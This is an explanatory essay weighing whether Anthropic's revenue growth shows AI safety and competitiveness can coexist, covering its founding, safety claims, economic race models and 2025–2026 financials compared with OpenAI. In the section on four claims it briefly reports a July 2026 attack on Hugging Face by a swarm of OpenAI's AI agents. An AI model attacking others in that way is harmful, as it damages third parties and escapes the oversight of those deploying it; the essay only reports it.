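# Does Anthropic's commercial success show that AI safety and competitiveness can coexist?

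## What Anthropic claims about safety and commercial success

Anthropic is a US company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it is a frontier developer, meaning it trains the most capable AI models of the day. Its leaders have long warned that such models could help people mount cyberattacks or design biological weapons, and that humans could lose control of the models. Work to prevent these outcomes is called AI safety.

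Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion between January and June 2026, about fourteen times the $1.16 billion of the same months in 2025, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Those figures are recognised revenue, the sales a company books in a period under accounting rules. Companies and journalists often quote run-rate revenue instead, which scales recent sales, often one month's, up to a year. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised a record $81.3 billion, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company's track record "validates the overall strategy". Whether it does depends on what the strategy was meant to show, which people at Anthropic have described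 in several different ways.

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus (Form S-1) with the US securities regulator, as it had to do before selling shares, and it amended the document a week later. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can appoint a majority of the directors. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

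### The founding premise

In 2020 Amodei was vice president for research at OpenAI, which had just signed a $1 billion deal with Microsoft. He and six senior colleagues resigned late that year and founded Anthropic in early 2021, according to the magazine profile *Inside Anthropic* (Perrigo, 2024). Former employees told Nolan, for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), that the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such powerful technology. Some added that Amodei had clashed personally with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that the founders also worried OpenAI was putting too much weight on commercial products. Amodei told Perrigo that the departures were about trust and shared values, but declined to say whether he had distrusted people at OpenAI.

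Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over commercial pressure, but their new company also had to sell products. Amodei told Perrigo that the dangers of advanced AI are “an empirical question”, and that answering it requires building and studying powerful systems. He put the cost of training Claude 3, released in March 2024, somewhere between $30 million and $300 million, and expected frontier models trained that year to cost on the order of $1 billion. On the same trend, the next generation would cost around $10 billion. Donations do not cover such costs, so the money has to come from customers or from investors who expect the company to have customers.

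The rest of the reasoning concerns influence. As Dubach summarises it in *Two Anthropics*, unless a developer that cares about safety is competitive at the frontier, developers that care less will set it. Being at the frontier also helps a company hire the best safety researchers and speak credibly on policy, and rivals who see its practices working may copy them. Anthropic hopes this will lead to what it calls a race to the top, in which developers try to outdo one another on safety. In his November essay, Amodei stressed that the phrase means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like pressure to spread them, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

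Amodei's main example of that pressure is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He wrote that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He is not a neutral witness, but the mechanism is plausible and does not depend on customers.

Anthropic's founding premise requires safety to be cheap enough for the company to stay at the frontier, but not to be profitable. Amodei told Kahn that at the start "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money". The idea that safety is itself a selling point came later.

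### The claim in its authors' words

Jack Clark, a co-founder who was then policy chief, made the boldest version of this claim when he told Perrigo that Anthropic's essential bet was to show in business that “a safer technology makes more money”.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended the company's Responsible Scaling Policy to TIME in 2025, arguing that competitors who saw Anthropic doing this well would “feel more incentivized to copy us”. The policy, first published in 2023 and since revised, is a set of voluntary rules on the safeguards that Anthropic's models need as they grow more capable. Kaplan's point about imitation differs from Clark's about profit, because a practice can spread without making anyone money, as safety rules in many industries do once enough people demand them.

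In December 2025, Amodei told Kahn, who was writing for Fortune, that Anthropic had found “synergies” between its safety work and the models that large companies wanted to buy, because “businesses value trust and reliability”. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), the reasoning is that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster.

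Anthropic's current wording dates from September 2026, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had sought a “middle way” between not building AI and building it recklessly fast. It wanted to show that a company could “build carefully and succeed commercially”, and it hoped that developers would compete with one another on safety. In November, after the listing, a company spokesperson repeated this statement to Nolan almost word for word.

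That sentence makes a more modest claim than Clark's, that a careful company can succeed commercially, without promising that care brings in more money. In the September essay, Amodei also proposed slowing the improvement of AI capabilities, which competition had not done. First, developers would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on pace, and finally governments would seek coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work “without sacrificing commercial advantage”. This suggests that a developer who slowed down alone would lose some of that advantage.

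### Four claims, and what would count against each

These statements run together four claims of rising strength, and evidence for a weak one often does duty for a strong one.

The weakest claim is that Anthropic has both built AI carefully and earned a great deal of money. A collapse in its income before the business had covered its costs would count against this, but most of the dispute is about the word "carefully". A developer can be more careful than its rivals and still not careful enough for the danger. Serious incidents caused by haste would count against the claim, as would dropping promised safeguards under competitive pressure. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has already had incidents similar to, though less severe than, the July 2026 attack by a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, another AI company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that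 many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". That is a forecast, so it cannot yet refute the claim, but it shows that some specialists are far from accepting that Anthropic has been careful.

The claim that Anthropic lost no market share because of safety is stronger than the claim that safety and competitiveness can coexist. Testing it would require comparing Anthropic with a version of the company that spent less on safety, which nobody can observe. Growth does not settle the question, because a firm can grow tenfold and still have sold less than it could have. The safety tax, or alignment tax, is researchers' term for the capability, speed, money or customers a developer loses by making its models safer. Any customer or technical lead that Anthropic demonstrably lost through caution would be evidence that its safety tax is above zero.

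Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures “could slow our capability gains” relative to competitors without similar constraints, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Prospectuses list possible risks, so the warning is weak evidence that safety measures have slowed the company. Amodei went further in November when he wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue, or substantial parts of its commercial lead, for its mission. If he is right, safety has hurt Anthropic commercially, and its success shows at most that it could absorb the losses. Anthropic has an interest in saying both that it made sacrifices, which is evidence of its sincerity, and that they were small, which would reassure rivals that they could do the same.

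Anthropic also claims that safety has won it customers. For this to be true, some buyers must have chosen Claude for its safety who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. (Salesforce is also an investor in Anthropic.) Kahn nonetheless judged that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did better than rivals at tasks they cared about, above all coding. The claim would be weaker if buyers chose on performance and price, and left when a rival's model overtook Claude even though Anthropic's safety practices had not changed. It would also be weaker if the buyers who praise safety mostly meant the protection of their own data.

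The strongest claim is that any frontier developer that took equal care would do equally well. This does not follow from Anthropic having won customers through safety. If buyers chose Anthropic because it was more careful than its rivals, its advantage would shrink as they caught up, and the last developer to adopt the safeguards would bear the expense and gain little. Imitation does not establish the claim either. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published policies similar to the Responsible Scaling Policy after Anthropic did, as Perrigo noted, but publishing a policy takes little effort. It would count against the claim if a rival adopted costly safeguards and lost ground, or cut its safeguards and grew just as fast. More likely, rivals will copy only the practices their customers will pay for, which would also be evidence against it.

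### Three kinds of safety spending

“Safety” covers work with very different economics, so all four claims need splitting again according to who benefits from the money.

Some safety work improves the product for its buyer, so a developer who cared only about profit would pay for it too. Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic pioneered, is a good example. The usual method trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer, while Constitutional AI trains it to follow an explicit set of principles. In an interview with Fortune (2023), Amodei said this makes the model easier to control and to make safe. Customers notice the result when the model follows instructions and keeps company secrets. Kate Jensen, an Anthropic executive, told Kahn that customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask.

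Other spending mostly protects people who are not Anthropic's customers. Anthropic removes certain material, such as papers on potentially dangerous viruses, from Claude's initial training data, and it runs separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers for misuse. It also employs investigators, who have caught Chinese hackers using Claude to penetrate infrastructure networks in Vietnam, Kahn reported. Economists call harms or benefits to people who are neither buyer nor seller externalities, and prices do not reflect them. Amodei was describing externalities when he told Perrigo about harms to people “outside the market transaction”. A company that uses Claude to write accounting software gets nothing from a filter against virus design, and it loses a little whenever a filter blocks an innocent request.

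Restraint means holding back for safety, for example by delaying a model, limiting access to it or refusing a contract. Its cost is mostly lost sales, which do not appear in accounts. Anthropic had finished training the first Claude by the summer of 2022 but delayed its release for more testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Perrigo estimated that the delay had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In April 2026, Anthropic at first offered its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations for cybersecurity work. It also opposed the use of AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, after which the US administration moved to restrict its government business, according to Financial Express.

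Sales figures are therefore good evidence about the commercial value of making models controllable and reliable, but poor evidence about the value of protecting third parties or of restraint. If controllable, reliable models sell well, everyone should have predicted it, including people who think markets leave bystanders unprotected. Evidence that protecting third parties is profitable would be customers who pay more or stay longer because other people are safer. Restraint would be profitable if it brought gains in trust, staff or later sales that outweighed the forgone sale. Amodei's story about recruits is evidence of this last kind, though he offers no figures.

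In Perrigo's profile, Clark says that safer technology makes more money, while Amodei, reflecting on the 2022 decision, describes a market that rewards companies for taking risks and punishes responsible ones. The two remarks are compatible if Clark was talking about making a better product and Amodei about showing restraint.

Some protections that businesses want for themselves also protect the public. Kahn wrote that business customers like that it is hard for users to push Claude into revealing company secrets, producing hate speech or explaining how to make a bioweapon. A bank wants none of those from its own chatbot. The same defence against manipulation can therefore serve both the bank and the public, and to that extent success in selling it is encouraging. But the bank has no commercial reason to care whether somebody else's account helps a bioweapon maker.

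### The opposing reading

Critics argue that Anthropic's success intensified a race the company had hoped to restrain, and that the money then committed it to going faster. Some told Perrigo in 2024 that its frontier models heightened competitive pressure, and Amodei concedes part of the point. He wrote that the race to the top works better if Anthropic leads, but that “being ahead also accelerates the field”. Soon after he called for slower progress, the company released Opus 5.5 to keep pace with OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). The nonprofit evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, largely with the help of AI, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reported. Anthropic also now has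 public shareholders to satisfy and contracts for future computing capacity, which it must often pay for whether or not it uses the capacity. Yeni Şafak put the contracts signed since late 2025 at $417 billion or more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will pace itself only if the whole industry does, and that its core plan is to have AI build better AI. The critics' argument is weakest on cause. OpenAI set off the boom with ChatGPT while Anthropic was still holding Claude back, so critics have to show that the race would have been slower had Anthropic stayed out.

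## What economic theory predicts for a developer that spends more on safety

Economists study competition over dangerous technology mainly through race models, in which a few developers each decide how much speed to give up for safety. In most of these models customers don't pay for safety, so the models describe restraint and the protection of third parties better than they describe work that makes a product more reliable. An older literature on quality and reputation better describes that work.

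### A race in which safety earns nothing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that many later papers start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

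A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, sets how much skill matters. Teams gain little by skimping on safety when µ is large, but when µ is near zero, skimping determines who wins and no team takes any precautions.

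Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, because who built the AI matters only if it avoids disaster. But with n teams, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain per unit cut, se/µ, equals the loss, 1/n. This gives s = µ/(en), or total safety if µ is at least en. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by making its AI more dangerous.

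When every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins and its safety depends only on its lead. If it is ahead of the second team by Δ, it chooses s = Δ/e, up to the ceiling of 1. In the intermediate case each team knows only its own capability, and the weak teams take the most risk. Setting e = 1 and µ = 2 in the authors' formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
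|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In the model, the risk rises as teams learn more about capabilities, which the paper calls surprising. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. It is usually higher when they know every team's capability than when they know only their own, but this order can reverse when enmity and µ are both low. Adding teams also usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

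The model gives some support to both readings of Anthropic's record. Adding a team makes disaster more likely in most cases, as the company's critics would expect. But a leader with a long lead can be safe and still win, which fits Amodei's view that the race to the top works better when Anthropic is in front. However, all teams in the model have the same preferences, so any other team with the same lead would choose the same safety level. The model therefore cannot show what difference a more conscientious entrant makes.

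It also assumes that the slightest lead wins everything. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later model of competition between states over dangerous military technology, relaxes this assumption. In its model, races are usually more dangerous the more a small lead in performance raises the probability of victory. Learning about rivals can lower the risk as well as raise it, since states that find they are far apart compete less. Small leads have so far not been decisive in frontier AI, where several developers earn large revenues at once. That could change if one of them pulled far ahead.

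### Whether one developer can slow down alone

In the race models of 2025 and 2026, a disaster would hit every firm, and firms can respond to one another. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of mental work. Dividing the industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

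*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a still bleaker result, in which players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. This is uncomfortably close to Anthropic's founding premise that others will build powerful AI anyway, so a careful developer should be among them. Each firm can reason this way and be right about its rivals, and by acting on that reasoning they cause the race they all fear.

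Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also found that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and everyone can end up better off. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm then has room to spend on both speed and safety. The result about commitment is the closest recent theory comes to an argument for Anthropic's strategy, but it requires the commitment to be credible. Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntarily and has revised it since, so a rival has no guarantee that the company will keep to it when doing so becomes expensive.

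*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a full stop to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, advances at a steady rate g between those extremes. While the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm cares only about its own profit, which grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

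The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race. Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level at the threshold cannot keep to a safe pace indefinitely, because either would gain by racing. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no firm would gain by abandoning alone. Above (1 − g)α, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. Between the two cutoffs, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race and also for both to keep to a safe pace, and they can get stuck in the worse one.

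Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, between the two. A firm with a small lead can either slow to the safe pace until its rival catches up or race at once. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make the leader race. If the rival were willing to keep to the safe pace once it caught up, both would stay safe permanently. In this middle range, one firm's decision to slow down therefore makes a difference only if the others were already willing to do the same.

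The comparison with *Strategic Preemption* shows that the models disagree about whether the risk of a shared catastrophe makes a firm slow down. The risk does not deter firms that expect the danger to be the same whether or not they hold back. It can deter Fudenberg and Koh's leader, because the leader's own speed determines how far the frontier gets ahead of safety. Anthropic's commercial success matters for this argument because a developer well behind the frontier would reduce the risk very little by slowing down.

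Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's model only once it is on sale. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build in secret. When danger is in the middle range, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei wants developers to admit, could shorten the delay by reporting on internal models.

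Faster information does not always help. In an earlier model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops developing cannot start again. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If news of a stop travels slowly, both may race for ever, which makes disaster certain. But quick news also gives each firm more reason to wait for its rival to stop first, so a moderate improvement in transparency can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Trust also matters, because every equilibrium ends in disaster when a firm thinks its rival is probably a type that never stops. Amodei described the same obstacle at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, saying he would prefer a general slowdown but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

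### When better safety methods bring more risk

Anthropic also hopes that its safety methods will spread. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three co-authors modelled what competing firms do when safety becomes cheaper. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by the research group Modeling Cooperation, explains the model for a wider audience. SPT stands for safety-performance tradeoff. A firm can accept more risk in return for a more capable system, and each level of safety has a maximum performance the firm can reach.

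A breakthrough in safety methods makes a system of the same performance safer. But firms can use the added safety to build a riskier, more capable system instead, and competition pushes them to do so. Economists call this risk compensation. With seat belts and bicycle helmets, it usually offsets only part of the safety benefit, but among rivals it can offset all of it. A safety breakthrough could in principle even raise the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

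The effect of better safety methods depends on how close a firm is to the performance boundary, the point at which further performance becomes prohibitively expensive. A firm that cares little about safety may already be there, in which case any improvement in safety methods makes its system safer. A more careful firm is further from the boundary and can use the improvement to increase capability instead. Small advances in safety may therefore do more good at careless firms than at careful ones, which is a difficulty for a company that presents itself as the careful developer.

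In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, faster safety progress widens the range of conditions under which firms pace themselves. Fudenberg and Koh treat safety progress as a moving limit below which development carries no risk, whereas in the SPT model firms choose how much risk to accept and can use any safety improvement to increase performance. Which model describes AI better depends on whether developers mostly use safety advances to make existing uses safer or to give their models more dangerous work, and a developer whose safety methods sell well may be doing either.

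### When buyers reward caution

The race models largely leave out customers, who might prefer a safer product. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) when ordinary incentives make caution profitable. Buyers must want safety and be able to tell how safe a product is, and the developer must know that both are true. The developer must also expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time, so that a bad reputation, a lawsuit or a burdensome new rule would cost it more than it saved by skimping on safety.

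They doubted that AI meets these conditions well. Few buyers can judge a complex model, and its developer may misjudge it too. Many of the harms fall on third parties, and a large enough disaster would exceed what any company could pay, so the threat of being sued is weakest where the damage is worst. Very fast progress could also leave courts and customers too little time to respond. Drug companies also have reason to hurry, but the authors thought that regulation, liability and the market keep them from racing to the bottom on safety by making them bear more of the cost of failures.

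A developer also loses less by being cautious than a simple race model implies if coming first brings little advantage. Askell and colleagues note that companies entering a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and often do better. The researchers treat firms as purely profit-seeking only as a worst case, and warn that treating companies this way can make them behave that way.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is a classic analysis of the problem that arises when buyers have difficulty judging quality, as they do with AI safety. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a bad one (a lemon), but the buyer does not, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who withdraw them. Average quality then falls and buyers offer still less, until, in the worst case, only lemons remain. Similarly, if customers cannot tell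 a careful AI developer from a careless one, they pay both the same, even though only the careful one has the extra cost of safety. The careful developer would more likely respond by cutting its safety spending than by leaving the market.

Reputation can repair this, as the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler showed in 1981. Their firms charge somewhat more than good quality costs to make, and customers who discover that they received poor quality do not come back. A firm then stays honest as long as the future income it would lose is worth more than what it would save by cheating. Suppose that poor quality saves a firm 20 a year per customer, that the interest rate is 10% and that customers notice after one year. A margin of 2 a year per customer is enough to keep the firm honest. If customers take five years to notice, the margin has to be about 12. (These figures are an illustration.)

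Reputation works best as an incentive to prevent failures that customers meet often. A business notices within weeks if a model ignores its instructions, but it may never find out how well the developer guards against a rare catastrophe. The developer's good record so far is weak evidence about an event that has not yet happened. Reputation gives developers still less reason to protect third parties, since even a fully informed customer gains nothing from their safety.

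### An illustration with two developers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that two developers each have 100 units of effort. The first puts all of it into capability, and the second puts 80 units into capability and 20 into safety. Buyers value each unit of capability at 1 and each unit of safety at v, so the first developer's product has a quality of 100 and the second's has a quality of 80 + 20v. The two developers split 100 sales in proportion to quality. Each sale by the first does 3 units of harm to third parties, and each sale by the second does 1.

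| Value of safety to buyers (v) | Careful developer's quality | Careful developer's share | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 44% | 211 |
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 200 |
| 1.5 | 110 | 52% | 195 |

If both developers ignored safety, the harm would be 300, so the careful one prevents a good deal of harm in every row. This doesn't affect its sales, because harm to third parties is not part of either firm's quality. If the harm per sale were a thousand times larger, the last column would grow a thousandfold, but the shares would not change. The developer would take this externality into account only if something, such as a liability claim, made it pay for the harm.

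The rival's best response also depends on v. If the rival also spends 20 units on safety, the two products are equally good and each firm has half the market, whatever v is. At v = 1.5, copying raises the rival's share from 48% to 50%, so the race to the top works as Anthropic describes. At v = 0, copying would cut the rival's share from 56% to 50%, so it does not copy, and the harm stays at 211 instead of falling to 100.

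In practice, buyers probably value the first units of safety more than later ones. Competition would then raise safety only until buyers valued one more unit of it the same as a unit of capability, regardless of how much harm to outsiders remained. The illustration also favors the careful developer by assuming that sales follow quality smoothly. If the better product took the whole market, as the highest scorer does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the careful developer would sell nothing at v = 0.

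### What theory allows of the four claims

The weakest claim, that a careful company can still do well, is consistent with theory. At v = 0 the careful developer still has 44% of the market, which could be a very large business if the market is growing quickly. The claim no longer holds in a decisive race, where a small handicap means losing everything, or if today's capability helps to build tomorrow's, so that a small gap keeps widening.

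If safety spending did not reduce Anthropic's market share, buyers must value that spending as a whole at least as highly as the capability it displaced. Even then, gains from some safety work can hide losses from the rest. Suppose that 10 of the 20 units go to making the model more reliable, which buyers value at 2 per unit, and the other 10 go to protecting third parties, which buyers value at 0. Quality is again 100 and the share 50%, the same as with no safety spending. But a rival that copied only the reliability work and spent the other 10 units on capability would reach a quality of 110 and take 52% of the market. A company's overall sales don't show whether it is in this position, and experiments that measure how each kind of safety work affects a model's performance give only part of the answer.

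The third claim, that safety can also win customers, holds if v is above 1 and buyers can either see the safety or rely on the developer's reputation for it. Both conditions are plausible for the controllability and data security of a model that a business uses every day. They are much less plausible for filters against bioweapons. A developer that refuses a contract or delays a release would have to benefit indirectly, such as by attracting the recruits Amodei describes.

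The strongest claim is that any developer taking equal care would do equally well. In the illustration, this holds only once every developer has adopted the same safeguards, and then none gains an advantage from its care. Competition alone can lead every developer to adopt safeguards that buyers value. In the race models, universal adoption of other safeguards depends on developers being able to observe one another and expecting their restraint to be returned, in conditions dangerous enough that they would rather slow down together than race. Otherwise, a developer that drops the safeguards gains at the expense of those that keep them, unless liability or regulation removes the gain.

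## Anthropic's revenue and market share, and why customers choose it

Anthropic's recognised revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.29 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Anthropic amended its prospectus in November to add third-quarter results. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reported that revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third. Subtracting the second-quarter figure from the first-half total gives $4.73 billion for the first quarter.

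Revenue therefore grew by about 144% between the first and second quarters but only 47% between the second and third. (Articles from before the amendment give preliminary figures of $16.8 billion and 45%.) Growth rates usually fall as a company gets larger, since the same dollar increase is a smaller share of the total. But Anthropic also added less revenue in the third quarter ($5.4 billion) than in the second ($6.8 billion).

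### Losses, profits and cash

Anthropic made an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, meaning that the cost of running the business exceeded its revenue by that amount. The loss shrank to $693 million in the first half of 2026, when a profit of $974 million in the second quarter offset much of a first-quarter loss of about $1.7 billion. Anthropic made another operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Over the nine months it came close to breaking even, losing about $1.3 billion, or 4% of its revenue.

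Most of the improvement came from computing, Anthropic's largest expense. The Indian Express reported that computing cost $8.95 billion in the first half, or 55% of revenue, down from twice its revenue a year earlier. The nine-month figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* imply that the share rose to about 58% in the third quarter, when Anthropic added $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts.

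The net loss for the first half was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of it was a charge on convertible notes and similar instruments. Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Amazon, Google and other backers had lent Anthropic money as debt that later turns into shares. If an investor lends $100 through a note that converts into shares worth $100, and the company's value then triples, the company owes shares worth $300. Accounting rules make it record a $200 loss, although it has paid nobody anything. The recorded loss therefore grows as investors value Anthropic more highly. In the second quarter, when it made its operating profit, it also recorded a net loss of $66.3 billion. Existing shareholders will own less of the company once the notes convert, but the charge doesn't show whether customers cover Anthropic's costs.

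Mowshowitz considers Anthropic profitable for most practical purposes. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. A business can gain cash while making an operating loss, because some costs, such as paying staff in shares, use no cash. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used less than $10 billion since its founding. Its compute commitments are many times larger than that, so breaking even today does not mean it will do so when those payments fall due.

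### Run-rate revenue and the comparison with OpenAI

Many of the best-known figures for Anthropic's growth measure run-rate revenue. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* put the run rate at $4 billion in July 2025 and above $9 billion by January 2026. The run rate reached $14 billion in February and $30 billion in April, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and had passed $47 billion by the time Anthropic announced its next funding round.

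Anthropic's run rate was above $9 billion in January, but its revenue for the previous year was about half that. A run rate is always higher than the past twelve months' revenue while sales are growing. It is also an unreliable forecast for Anthropic, because about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to how much they use Claude. Some large customers have committed to minimum spending, but others can cut back at any time.

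OpenAI is private, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks. Its 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to audited documents that Quartz (2026) described as obtained and independently verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* takes its figure for the first quarter of 2026 from a report by The Information, a technology news site, which cited documents that OpenAI had shared with shareholders. Business Today's *OpenAI's revenue hits $10 billion* gives second-quarter growth of 18%, which implies revenue of about $6.7 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) bases its third-quarter figure on one unnamed person. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* gives the same revenue and takes the profit margins from documents seen by The Wall Street Journal.

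| 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue | Anthropic's operating result | OpenAI's operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | −$9.3 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$10.1 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $10 billion | −$0.6 billion | −$10.9 billion |

In 2025 OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was about 70% higher than OpenAI's and its losses were far smaller, although OpenAI's revenue was growing slightly faster. OpenAI's operating results for the second and third quarters are adjusted figures that leave out some costs, so they probably make its finances look better than they were.

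The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, as *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) points out. The marketplaces of cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half. If they brought in the same share in the third quarter, they would have to keep about 85% of those sales for Anthropic's remaining revenue to fall to OpenAI's $10 billion. No plausible commission is that high, so Anthropic would very likely still lead, though by less, if both companies counted revenue the same way.

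### Market share depends on what one counts

Ramp, a financial technology company, processes card and invoice payments for more than 50,000 businesses, most of them American. Its monthly AI index measures the share of them that pay each AI developer. In May 2025 only 9% paid Anthropic. Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3%, and by October it led by 44.8% to 40.6%, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian (2026).

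The index is limited because it records only whether a business pays a developer, not how much, and because Ramp's customers include a larger share of venture-backed technology firms than American businesses as a whole do. Tech Times' *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026) noted that such firms already tended to prefer Anthropic's products for programmers.

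Many businesses pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for some AI product. Since 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, at least 28.6% must have paid both, which is half of those buying AI. Anthropic's customers in Ramp's data have therefore often added Claude alongside ChatGPT, perhaps for one department, instead of choosing between them. They can move work between the two from month to month.

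Ramp's data on spending is less favorable to Anthropic. *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* (方, 2026) reports that in August 2026, when Anthropic led in the number of paying firms, its Fable 5 model took 11.4% of all spending on language models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 23%. These are shares for single models, and Anthropic sells several, so they do not show which company earned more. Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought (tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers charge), and Sol for 25%. Customers were therefore paying about twice as much per token for Fable 5 as for Sol, so at least some of them thought it was worth a higher price.

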